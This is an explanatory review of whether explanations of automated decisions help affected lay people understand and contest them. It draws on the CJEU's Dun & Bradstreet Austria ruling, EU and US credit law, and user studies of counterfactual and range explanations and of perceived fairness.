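# Do AI explanations help affected lay people understand and contest decisions?

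## What is an explanation of an automated decision, and what is it for?

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use automated systems to help decide whom to lend to, hire, insure or pay. Such a system takes information about a person, called features (such as income or years at the same address), and returns a score, a ranking or a verdict. An explanation of an automated decision describes how the system got from those features to that result. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have required organisations to give such explanations to people they turn down, partly on the theory that people who know the reasons for a decision can dispute it when the reasons are bad.

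The same explanation can reach people in different positions. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. The user is the person who makes the decision with the AI system's help, such as a loan officer who sees a score. The reviewer is the person who checks an AI-assisted decision, either before the organisation issues it or on appeal. An explanation that helps a loan officer decide when to overrule a score may be useless to the applicant, who wants the loan or, failing that, a reason for the refusal.

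### A refused phone contract

The leading European ruling on what a person subject to an automated decision may demand is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

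CK asked how the company had reached that result. It gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to supply meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It then sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the court's decision, declined to do so, saying the company had already provided enough information.

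CK sued again, and this time the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to say what a sufficient answer would contain. The expert wanted CK to have the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value the company assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores that the same calculation produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The court asked the CJEU whether the law required this much disclosure.

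The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Researchers call such an explanation faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the output and doesn't merely sound plausible. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the explanation CK received merely sounded plausible. The CJEU ruled that if the assessment that led to her application's rejection differed from the one the company had shown her, the company had to explain the difference.

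The Court disagreed with the expert about the form an explanation should take. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the law, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company must still explain a complicated system, and the person must at least be able to understand which of her data the system used. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Explaining Explainability*, a paper on credit scoring, that the judges had this sort of explanation in mind. The Court was more tentative, writing that the national court "could, inter alia" find it adequate.

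Under the ruling, a person can also verify the raw data about her through a separate part of the same right of access. If a company claims trade secrets, it must show the disputed material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access in advance, as Austria's did. But the person may never see the best evidence that an explanation is false, even if a judge does.

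### One refusal, four explanations

An invented case makes the forms of explanation easier to compare. Joan applies to a bank for a loan, and the bank's system refuses her based on four features. One feature is wrong because the bank has filed another customer's missed payment under her name. She could receive any of the following explanations.

| Form of explanation | What Joan would receive |
|---|---|
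| List of the data held | Income £32,000. Six years at current address. Other debts £4,000. One missed payment in the past two years. |
| Feature-importance explanation | The missed payment counted most against you, followed by your income. Your time at your address counted in your favour. |
| Counterfactual explanation | With £5,000 more income you would have been approved. |
| Decision rule | One point for each £1,000 of income and two for each year at the current address, minus ten for each missed payment in the past two years and one for each £1,000 of other debt. The bank approves applicants with 35 points or more. |

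The list puts the mistake in front of her, but gives no hint of whether it mattered. She might shrug it off.

A feature-importance explanation lists the features that counted most and usually shows which way each pushed the decision. In Joan's case, the missed payment comes first. But this ranking depends on a comparison she cannot see. The bank compared her with a typical applicant who has an income of £38,000, four years at one address, no missed payments and the same debts. Relative to that applicant, Joan lost ten points for the missed payment and six for her income. If the bank had chosen a typical income of £50,000, she would have lost eighteen points for her income, and income would have topped the list, even though nothing about Joan or the rule had changed.

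The counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the outcome to change, is the easiest to grasp. Joan has 30 points, and £5,000 more income would have brought her to the threshold. That explanation is true, but it leads her away from the error. Removing the missed payment would have brought her to 40 points, and three more years at her address would also have been enough. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, stress that a decision has no single counterfactual explanation. Software that generates them often searches for the smallest change that flips the outcome, but somebody must first choose a scale on which to compare £5,000 with one missed payment, and that choice largely determines what Joan learns.

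Because the decision rule has only four terms, she can use it to work out everything for herself, including what would happen if she paid off her debts (34 points, one short). But as Bauer and colleagues point out, credit scoring increasingly draws on hundreds of interacting variables, and a full statement of such a model would be the sort of complex formula that the CJEU thought inadequate.

### What Joan might want it for

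Joan may simply want to know why. People look for explanations especially when an outcome clashes with what they expected, and an answer can satisfy them even if nothing else follows. Self-rated understanding, her own estimate of how well she understands, is separate from measured understanding, which is what she gets right when tested on how the system behaves. After reading the feature-importance explanation, she might call it perfectly clear and still be unable to say whether paying off her debts would have been enough.

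She may instead want to get the loan next year. Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time, on the assumption that the present decision is correct. Huang and Grote describe this setting as cooperative, in that the applicant assumes that the model is sound and that the lender's advice reflects how it works. The advice must concern things she can change. Learning that she would have got an interview had she been three years younger doesn't help a job applicant get one next time. Even when an applicant can change a feature, a counterfactual explanation gives her a target without telling her how to reach it, and changing one feature can change others. If Joan takes a better-paid job in another town, she gains points for income but loses twelve for her address, so following the advice to earn £5,000 more would not get her the loan.

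Contesting means arguing that a decision already made is wrong and should be reversed. It is adversarial, since the bank may have reasons to prefer that Joan not find the mistake. For recourse, Joan needs to know which features she can change, but to contest the decision she needs to know which ones are false or which the bank should not have used. The latter, such as race, sex and age, are mostly features a person cannot readily change. Huang and Grote therefore argue that one counterfactual explanation cannot be expected to serve both purposes. Their argument is in tension with the CJEU's ruling, which based the right to an explanation on the right to contest but offered as sufficient a kind of answer that researchers have developed mainly for recourse.

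Joan might also object to the bank counting years at an address at all, because this penalises anyone who has recently arrived in the country. Her objection would then be about justification, meaning whether the bank should use the system. An explanation of her own refusal can't settle that question. It has to be settled with error rates, comparisons between groups of applicants, and checks on whether the system predicts what it is supposed to. One of Huang and Grote's examples is a system that used the cost of patients' care to measure how much care they needed. They hold the developer and the institution responsible for justifying the system. Experts do the work, and the public is entitled to know that somebody competent has done it. When a decision is contested, however, the decision subject has to find the error.

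Developers use explanations to find faults in a model before they release it to the public. In a well-known case that Bauer and colleagues recount, an explanation method revealed that an image classifier was telling wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal states and computations, also began as a tool for experts.

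### What the law promises

In the European Union, the main source of rights is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h), on which CK relied, adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

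Many lenders could avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions if a clerk's signature were enough to exempt them. The CJEU narrowed this loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter a contract. Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also requires member states to let consumers obtain from the lender a clear and comprehensible explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment, and the directive provides for a review of the decision.

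The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that are not solely automated. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets a person ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment and creditworthiness assessment, but only to the extent that other EU law does not already grant it.

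It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. *Article 113* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies the Act as a whole from 2 August 2026 and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 86 is therefore formally in force, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections. The recital explaining the delay does not mention Article 86. An applicant refused a loan in December 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR.

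American law has concentrated on credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must send an adverse-action notice with the specific, principal reasons. Citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. Joan's notice would therefore resemble a short feature-importance explanation. *Circular 2022-03* (2022), guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), says applicants can use these notices to try to improve their credit status or to get a mistake corrected. These uses match recourse and contesting. The circular adds that lenders using complex algorithms must also give specific reasons. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) warns that ticking a reason on the standard checklist suffices only if that reason is specific and was in fact a principal one. It also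 says that a separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires notices from employers, landlords and insurers who act on a consumer report.

The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, and its page for the 2023 one is now labelled "archived". The duty itself survives because it comes from the statute and its implementing rule, Regulation B. The agency amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes three major changes, none of which concerns notices. Under one of them, the agency now holds that the Act does not cover disparate impact, meaning practices that are neutral on their face but harm a protected group. An applicant who learned from her notice that a neutral-looking feature had led to her rejection would have a weaker objection under the new rule, however good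 the explanation. From 2027, California will require businesses to give notice before they use automated systems for significant decisions, and to offer an opt-out and an appeal.

### From an explanation to a changed decision

According to the subheading of the CJEU's press release on CK's case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". A good deal has to happen between understanding a decision and challenging it.

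Joan must first understand the explanation, in the measured sense. Then she must notice that something is wrong by comparing the explanation with facts she knows, and the counterfactual explanation about income gives her nothing to compare. Next she needs grounds, meaning an error or impropriety that the bank or a court would recognise. A feeling that the refusal was harsh is not enough, and evidence that is good enough to start a review may not be enough to overturn the decision. She must then object, which takes time and may not succeed. Finally, somebody with the power to change the outcome must hear her, look at the evidence and be willing to depart from the system's result.

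Losses add up along such a chain. If four in five of the people who reached each step completed it, only about a third of those who started would complete all five. An experiment in which participants rate an explanation as clear tests, at best, part of the first step.

People can also start partway along the chain. CK had no usable explanation when she complained, only a refusal that made no sense beside a good score. To show that explanations help people contest decisions, a study therefore has to compare people who received one with people who received only the refusal. CK's case also shows how much can depend on the last step. More than five years after an Austrian court first ruled in her favour, she was still litigating over the explanation, and the judges were not reviewing the decision to refuse her the phone contract.

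## Do explanations help lay people understand how a decision was made?

Someone who is refused a loan can't dispute the decision until they understand what the bank has told them about it. To test whether explanations help people understand, researchers show them a decision and an explanation, then ask them questions. How well people appear to understand depends heavily on which questions they are asked.

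### How researchers measure understanding

Researchers can test understanding by describing a new case and asking people what the system would decide. They can also ask about how the system works, including which features matter, whether each one helps or hurts an applicant, and what a refused applicant should change. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes interviews that used both methods. Participants studied explanations of the score that an AI system had given an applicant called Alex. They said whether his score would rise or fall if one of his features increased, and what he could change to reach a score of 50. They also had to predict a second applicant's score from Alex's explanations alone. That prediction is hard because an explanation of one decision may not hold for another. For example, if a bank tells Joan that her missed payment counted most against her, she still doesn't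 know what would count most against her neighbour.

It is quicker to ask people how well they understand, or what they think of the explanation. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports a study in which each participant rated twelve counterfactual explanations on five questions, including whether the explanation was satisfying.

Tests and self-ratings can disagree for several reasons. People are poor judges of their own understanding. For example, they overestimate how well they understand how complex things work, an error the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. A person can also understand an explanation perfectly and still fail the test because the explanation leaves out information the test requires, as Joan's feature-importance explanation left out her debts. Self-ratings also have no fixed standard,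 so someone who learns that a system has more parts than she thought may rate her understanding lower than before, although she knows more.

VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, describe two earlier experiments in which explanations affected measured and self-rated understanding differently. Cheng and colleagues (2019) tested people on a model for university admissions. Those who saw bars showing how much each feature had contributed answered more questions correctly than those who saw no explanation, but they did not rate their understanding any higher. Wang and Yin (2021) found that counterfactual explanations improved measured understanding of a model that predicted reoffending, but raised only self-rated understanding of a model that classified forest cover.

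### Ranges against single values

VanNostrand and colleagues ran an experiment in September 2023. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on public loan data. The model approved or rejected applications based on the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, and the loan's size and term. The 252 participants were American adults who take paid surveys online. Each played an applicant whom the model had rejected.

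About half the participants received single-point counterfactuals, meaning one exact set of values that would have led to approval. The others received ranges, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature and a guarantee that any application inside all four ranges would succeed. Both kinds of explanation appeared as a table, a sentence, or a set of number lines, and participants were randomly assigned to one of the six resulting groups.

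Ranges might help in Joan's case. From a single-point explanation, she would learn that she would get the loan with an income of £37,000 and everything else unchanged. Suppose she then finds a job at £38,000 but borrows another £2,000 to move house. Her new application would look very close to the one in the explanation, but under the bank's rule she would have 34 points, one short of the threshold. With a range explanation, the bank could promise approval to anyone with an income of £37,000 to £60,000, at least six years at one address, debts of no more than £4,000 and no more than one missed payment. Joan could see at once that her new debt put her outside the ranges.

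The researchers tested participants with twelve questions of three types, four of each. Some asked which of two changes, if either, was more likely to get an application approved. Others described a new application and asked for the model's likely decision. The rest described an approved application and asked which feature, if changed slightly, would most easily lead to a rejection. Participants also rated their agreement with five statements, such as "I understand the criteria for loan approval".

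| Measure | Single points | Ranges | Effect size (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 | 0.47 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 | 0.20 |
| Predictions made with confidence, out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 | 0.15 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in a score associated with the kind of explanation, after excluding the variation associated with the presentation. VanNostrand and colleagues class all three effects as large, and the first is very large for an experiment on people.

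Someone who guessed every answer could expect about 4.3 correct, if a prediction counts as correct whenever it falls on the right side of the scale. People with single-point explanations averaged only about one more than that, yet they rated their understanding slightly above the middle of the rating scale.

Participants' written comments help to explain the low scores. Of the 125 people given single-point explanations, 45 described judging whether an application was "close" to the approved one. Closeness is an unreliable guide because the model may reject an application close to the approved one and approve one that is further away. Only 14 of the 127 people given ranges did this. More often they checked whether each value fell within its limits, and 42 looked for the feature with the least room to move, or "wiggle room", as some called it.

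The ranges also contained information that the single points lacked, and some questions depended on it. For the questions about small changes, the researchers moved one feature close to the end of its approved range. Participants with the ranges could read off the answer, while those with a single point could not see where the limit was. The explanation stayed on the screen throughout, so the score measures how well people used it. That is a fair test for someone holding a letter from a bank, but it doesn't show that people had learned how the model worked. Since every participant received some explanation, the experiment also can't show whether a single-point counterfactual is better than none.

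How the explanations were presented made almost no difference to measured understanding (partial η² = 0.002), and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about 22 to 1. Presentation also had no clear effect on self-ratings. However, people shown number lines finished the questions in about six minutes, two minutes faster than those who read sentences. VanNostrand and colleagues caution that their three designs shared the same layout and colours, so a bolder design might have had a larger effect.

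People with higher self-ratings and more confident predictions tended to score higher on the test. Together the two measures accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. Some of that link may reflect which explanation people received, because ranges raised self-ratings, confidence and test scores.

Many participants understood the explanations' advice but wanted a justification for it. Some explanations advised applicants to earn less or borrow more because the model had learned such patterns from its data, and 69 of the 252 participants said they were confused about why the model required those values. One wrote that the explanation was clear but "WHY those criteria are valid does not make sense". A few suspected the lender of being "sketchy" or "predatory".

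Joan's case also shows a limit that the test could not detect. Her range explanation allows up to one missed payment, so she would read that her record on this feature was good enough. She might answer all twelve questions correctly and yet be less inclined than before to query the false entry. A separate test is needed to measure whether people can spot a wrong decision, such as the one the UK Financial Conduct Authority has run.

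### When the explanation is no longer on the screen

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, report an experiment from early 2025 that did include people who received no explanation. Its 236 participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses with help from an AI system, so they were users, not decision subjects. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups: no explanation, feature-importance scores, single-point counterfactuals or ranges. The counterfactuals described how a house would have had to differ for the AI system to value it at €50,000 less.

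In each of the first twenty rounds, participants saw ten features of a house and the AI system's estimate of its price, and all but one group also saw an explanation. They then estimated the true price themselves. Only the group shown ranges did significantly better than the group with no explanation, by about a sixth of a standard deviation on a transformed scale. The other two groups also did slightly better, but the differences could easily have been due to chance.

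The next twenty rounds tested whether participants had learned how the AI system priced houses. They saw only the features of the house and had to estimate both its true price and the AI system's prediction. After each answer, they saw the correct figures and the explanation. No group was significantly better than any other at either estimate.

The first result is weaker evidence that people understood the model better than Röber and colleagues suggest. The AI system's estimate was on the screen, so people could get closer to the true price just by staying closer to that estimate. Predicting the system's output is a more direct test of understanding, and the explanations made no detectable difference there. The differences between the three types of explanation were also not significant, although the paper's abstract calls ranges clearly superior. The experiment supports a small benefit from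 ranges, compared with no explanation, while people can see the ranges.

This is much less than VanNostrand and colleagues found, though the two experiments tested similar things. Their participants could usually find the answer in the explanation itself. Röber's participants had to form a general idea of a ten-feature model from a series of explanations, each covering only a small part of its behaviour. The task was also long and demanding, and Röber and colleagues acknowledge that some of the online participants, who were paid a small fee, may not have tried very hard. Still, most decision subjects will see only one explanation rather than a series of forty.

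Röber and colleagues also review earlier work on single-point counterfactuals. People consistently say that these explanations help, but several experiments in 2021 and 2022 did not find that they improved measured understanding.

### Giving people control over the explanation

People might understand a decision better if they can generate their own explanations instead of being given just one. In Cheng and colleagues' 2019 admissions experiment, people understood the model better when they could explore it with sliders. But interactive explanations usually give people more information as well as more control, so it's hard to know which helped.

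Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tried to separate them in a laboratory experiment in Karlsruhe. Their model sorted cases into two classes using five features, labelled A to E, only three of which affected the outcome. The labels were deliberately meaningless so that participants could not rely on what they already believed about loans or jobs.

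Sixty-four students spent half an hour exploring ten cases and generating as many sets of counterfactual explanations as they liked. The software always used the same settings for one group. For another, it randomly varied which features the counterfactuals were likely to change. The remaining students controlled this themselves, using sliders to protect a feature from change or exclude it altogether.

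Letting students adjust the settings with sliders made no difference to their measured understanding. Those with sliders averaged 7.4 out of 10, compared with 7.7 for students with either fixed or random settings. The students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, and they reported more frustration and mental effort. They also rated their own understanding lowest, at 3.1 out of 7, compared with 4.3 in the fixed group.

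Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the fixed group may have had an illusion of explanatory depth, since they had seen less of the system but felt surer that they understood it. They cite Chromik and Butz (2021), who found that lay people are especially prone to this illusion and that having less information can make it worse. But both groups scored about the same on knowledge, so the fixed group may have been overconfident, or the students with sliders may have underrated their understanding after a tiring half hour. Either way, a designer who relied on self-ratings would have concluded that sliders reduced understanding.

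The result is weaker evidence about lay people than about the effect of giving users control over the explanation settings. All the students were taking technical subjects, about half were studying computer science, and all had first passed a short quiz on counterfactual explanations. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and scores were high enough to leave limited room for improvement. The comparison between the random-settings group and the slider group is the most informative, because both could see explanations produced under many different settings. The fixed group could ask for just as many explanations, but always under the same settings.

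### Explaining a whole system in person

We learn little from these experiments about what people would have asked for. Timothée Schmude and Laura Koesten, researchers in Vienna, explored this with colleagues in three interview studies. All three used an algorithm that Austria's public employment agency had planned to introduce. It estimates a job-seeker's chance of finding work and sorts people into high, medium and low groups. The algorithm is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. The features include age, gender, education, citizenship and, for women only, caring responsibilities.

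The agency would have given job-seekers in the high group less support, because it expected them to find work quickly, and referred those in the low group to another facility. A counsellor could have overruled the algorithm but would have had to give a reason. The agency put the project on hold in 2021 after legal objections, before any live use.

For *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues explained the algorithm to 30 people with a flowchart that followed a fictional job-seeker. Ten participants read text beside the chart, ten heard a researcher talk them through it, and ten clicked through an interactive version. All 30 then had to explain how the algorithm would treat a new case, and why it had put two similar job-seekers, a woman with caring responsibilities and a man without them, in different groups.

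The researchers looked for six signs of understanding taken from education research: explaining, interpreting, applying, taking a critical perspective, empathising and reflecting on oneself. Nobody showed all six, although several people combined up to four in a single answer. Unemployed people tended to empathise with the job-seeker, while people with no experience of the agency more often assessed the algorithm with detachment. Both responses are reasonable, but a test based only on predictions would miss the empathy.

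Some participants could not reconstruct what they had just learned. A car mechanic who had read the text version said, "they simply take the data and... I don't know how to explain it". Participants couldn't look back at the explanation during the tasks, and forgetting was common, especially among those with less education. Participants had the most difficulty with the text version. Those who had talked with a researcher showed more of the six signs, but they also spoke more, so they had more chances to show them. The comparison is only suggestive because each version had ten participants, and 22 of the 30 were university graduates.

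### What people want to know

In *Information That Matters* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues let participants ask their own questions about an AI system. Twelve people considered the Austrian algorithm, and twelve considered a wristband that monitors older people and raises an alarm when they fall. Participants included job-seekers, retired people, job counsellors and care workers. They were asked to vote on whether to adopt the system, as if in a small referendum. They had fifteen minutes to ask a researcher anything they liked, and another fifteen with a list of questions that AI practitioners had supplied for an earlier study.

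The researchers counted 388 questions and sorted them into four categories, which became the basis of a question bank for novices.

| Category | Questions asked | What people wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| System specifications | 187 | Which features it uses, what it can do, what mistakes it makes |
| Use | 89 | How staff will work with it, how it fits into the organisation, what it costs |
| Context | 69 | Why anyone is introducing it, who is responsible, whether it is right |
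| Data | 43 | Where the data come from, whether they are correct and safe |

None of the kinds of question about use or context appeared on the practitioners' list. These two categories made up about two-fifths of the questions, and a standard explanation of a decision could answer almost none of them. A feature-importance explanation or a counterfactual doesn't include the agency's motives or the name of the person in charge. Another 51 questions, in the category of system specifications, concerned errors, limitations and reliability, which an explanation of one person's result doesn't cover either. By this count, more than half of the questions were outside the scope of the four kinds of explanation that Joan might receive.

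Participants might have asked fewer technical questions without the practitioners' list, since many of those questions came up only after they had seen it. But the wristband inflated the number of questions about use, thirty of which were about practical matters such as whether the wearer could shower with it. With the employment algorithm, people asked more about features, the reasons for introducing it and its effect on conversations between counsellor and job-seeker.

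Some participants wanted to know what they could do about a result. One job-seeker asked, "Is there such a thing as a right of appeal?" and a counsellor asked how corrections would work. People preparing to contest a decision would ask such questions. However, the participants were voting on a system, and someone who had just lost a benefit might ask less about the agency's motives and more about her own file.

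### Self-ratings that fall as people learn

Before the questions began, only four of the 24 participants said they did not understand their system well. Some had little basis for their confidence. One 80-year-old attributed their high rating to watching television programmes about AI.

After half an hour of questions and answers, four people rated their understanding higher, six rated it lower, thirteen gave the same rating and one did not answer. Confidence in the vote rose for nine people, without a matching rise in their self-rated understanding.

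Only one person, a 50-year-old job-seeker, reported at the end that they didn't understand the system: "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." Someone who has found a gap in their understanding is better placed than someone who hasn't, provided they can get help to fill it, but a self-rating scale records this as harm. This participant wanted to know how the researcher would have voted. Schmude and colleagues call this outsourcing, which means relying on someone else's understanding instead of your own. It can be sensible, and most people do the same with a lawyer or a doctor, but it leaves them dependent on whoever they ask.

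*Information That Matters* did not test participants' understanding, so we don't know whether those whose ratings fell had learned more. A third study, *Better Together?* (2024), did include a test. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues gave 43 people explanations of the Austrian algorithm on sheets of paper, with 36 questions and answers in all. Twelve people worked alone and the other 31 worked in eight groups. The test had four questions about a fictional job-seeker called Harald: whether he could change his data, which group the algorithm would put him in, what support he would get and whether he could appeal.

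Self-ratings of understanding rose for twelve people, fell for eleven and stayed the same for twenty. They were a poor guide to performance. One person who had answered all four questions correctly went from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale, while another with two correct answers went from 1 to 4. A counsellor whose rating had not changed said that their understanding was "much more informed now than the first superficial one". Schmude and colleagues call this calibrating, meaning that people judge what they know against what they now think there is to know. They suggest also asking people how much they have learned, though that would still be a self-report.

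People who worked alone answered about three of the four questions correctly on average, compared with about two in the groups. They read more of the sheets and often calculated Harald's chance of employment exactly. Group members explained things to each other and noticed consequences that one person might have missed, which the four questions didn't measure. Members of one group compared two fictional job-seekers and found that a woman with a degree in a technical field scored far below a man with only compulsory schooling. Education may explain some of the difference between individuals and groups, because eleven of the twelve individuals had been to university, compared with about half of the group members.

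The groups that represented decision subjects had the most trouble. They contained eight people, mostly job-seekers, and none of them answered more than two of the four questions correctly. One gave up on a question, saying "I'm too stupid for that". Another compared the sheets to letters from a court: "I understand every single word, but I don't understand the context." Eight people are too few to generalize about job-seekers, but these were the people the algorithm would have sorted, and the researchers had designed the sheets for novices. An average that included university graduates and retired professionals would have hidden their difficulty.

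### How far the results carry over to larger systems

The best-supported gain is in answering questions about the case an explanation describes, while people have the explanation in front of them. They do this better when it shows where the limits lie. The effect in the loan experiment was too large to dismiss, and the house-price experiment offers some support in a different setting. There is less evidence that explanations help people predict how the system will treat new cases. Cheng and colleagues found such a gain in 2019, but Röber and colleagues did not. Explanations can raise or lower people's ratings of their own understanding, and these ratings alone are weak evidence that an explanation has worked.

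Even the narrow gain appeared under favourable conditions. The loan model had four features and the Karlsruhe model had five. Participants in both experiments received training in how to read the explanations, and the researchers excluded people who failed basic checks. Applicants who receive a refusal letter get no training, and they include any who would misread it.

Ranges become harder to use as a model uses more features. An applicant can check four pairs of limits for a model with four features, but a credit model with 300 features would need 300 pairs. A lender could show only the few that the applicant has to change, but then the promise of approval would hold only while all the others stayed within limits she couldn't see. According to VanNostrand and colleagues, some methods for finding ranges also cannot guarantee that every case inside them would succeed. One method does guarantee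 this but becomes impractical for models of a realistic size, and a faster version of it gives up the guarantee. Without the guarantee, an applicant could understand a range perfectly, meet it and still be refused again.

Counterfactual explanations are harder to apply to systems that read text, such as a language model that ranks job applications. VanNostrand and colleagues describe them as best suited to data in tables, where each feature has a name and a value. A covering letter has no feature like income, for which an explanation can give a range such as £37,000 to £60,000. An applicant could be told that a different sentence would have changed the ranking, but would not know which other sentences would have done the same.

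A simple model doesn't guarantee understanding either. The sheets in *Better Together?* contained everything needed to work out Harald's chance of employment by hand, but none of the eight groups did.

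## Do explanations make people see a decision as fair?

People may have firm opinions about whether a decision was fair even if they can't work out how a system reached it. Psychologists studied such opinions in courts and workplaces long before companies automated decisions. They found that people who lose out can still see the result as fair, depending partly on how the decision-maker reached and explained it.

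Researchers distinguish several kinds of perceived fairness. Distributive fairness concerns the outcome, such as whether an applicant deserved it. Procedural fairness concerns the process, including whether it is consistent, unbiased and open to correction. Informational fairness concerns whether the applicant received an adequate explanation. An explanation should raise informational fairness almost by definition, but it may not make the process or the outcome seem fairer. Researchers measure all of these by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "The decision-making process was fair". People can agree with such statements even when the decision is wrong.

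### The style of an explanation

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested whether the style of an explanation affects how fair people think a decision is. Participants read about fictional people whom a computer system had denied a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, or whose bank accounts it had frozen. Some participants read feature-importance or counterfactual explanations. Others read a demographic explanation, which gives the outcomes of people of the same sex, age or income, or a case-based one, which describes a similar person from the system's training data. In one case-based explanation, an insurer told a driver about an earlier customer with a similar record who later had an accident.

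In the main online experiment, 325 people each rated twelve cases, with either one style of explanation throughout or none. The style had little effect on their ratings, except on whether they thought the process was fair in the loan cases and whether they thought the system had considered appropriate features. Ratings differed much more between scenarios than between styles.

Another 65 people saw the same person turned down by four lenders or insurers, each explaining its decision in a different style. This time, participants rated case-based explanations as less fair than counterfactual ones, and sometimes less fair than the others too. People seem to notice the style of an explanation mainly when they can compare it with another, but most applicants receive only one letter at a time.

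Interviews with 19 people in a laboratory suggest why case-based explanations did badly. Several participants objected to a system judging one person by what others had done. Counterfactual explanations were better received because they showed what could change the outcome. One participant thought the bank had done the right thing in a loan case: "reject him, but give him alternatives". Another doubted that fairness applied, reasoning that a computer only does what people tell it to.

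The main statistical tests compared the four styles with one another, so they don't show whether any explanation is better than none. Later experiments tested that directly.

### The amount of information

In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) told 397 people that a finance company had refused someone a home loan. One group learned only this. The other groups also learned that an automated system had made the decision, and each received more information about it than the one before. The explanations came from a working model trained on public loan data, whereas Binns and colleagues had made theirs up.

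| What participants saw | Informational fairness (1 to 5) | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Had enough information to judge fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 | 21% |
| Features used | 2.93 | 3.10 | 54% |
| Features, ranked by importance | 3.30 | 3.43 | 63% |
| Features, ranking and three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 | 78% |

The last column may overstate satisfaction, because it counts people who left the question blank as satisfied. The rise in informational fairness is unsurprising, since it largely shows that people noticed they had received more information. Trust rose only about half as much. In a statistical model of the results, extra information raised trust because it made people feel better informed. Once the researchers accounted for that feeling, extra information slightly lowered trust.

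Participants' comments suggest a reason for this. The list of features showed that the system used gender, and many participants objected. But those who also saw the ranking learned that gender counted least, which reassured many of them. One wrote that gender could play a part in the decision, "but not a big one so it's good as it is". The ranking was accurate, but someone who thinks gender should play no part in lending still has just as much reason to object after reading it.

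### An explanation or a right of appeal

Perceived fairness could also depend on what the applicant can do next. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, varied several safeguards at once. Their 267 participants read that a bank's system had refused someone called Kim a loan to buy a house or go on holiday. Some participants saw an explanation that combined feature importance with counterfactuals. Some read that a bank employee checked any decision the system made with low confidence. Some learned that Kim could appeal, either by sending new information or by asking for a different human to make a new decision.

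Explanations raised perceived informational fairness, and the option to appeal raised perceived procedural fairness. Both effects were large by the usual standards. The promise of oversight by a bank employee had no detectable effect on perceived procedural fairness, although European law relies heavily on human intervention as a safeguard. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about seven to one.

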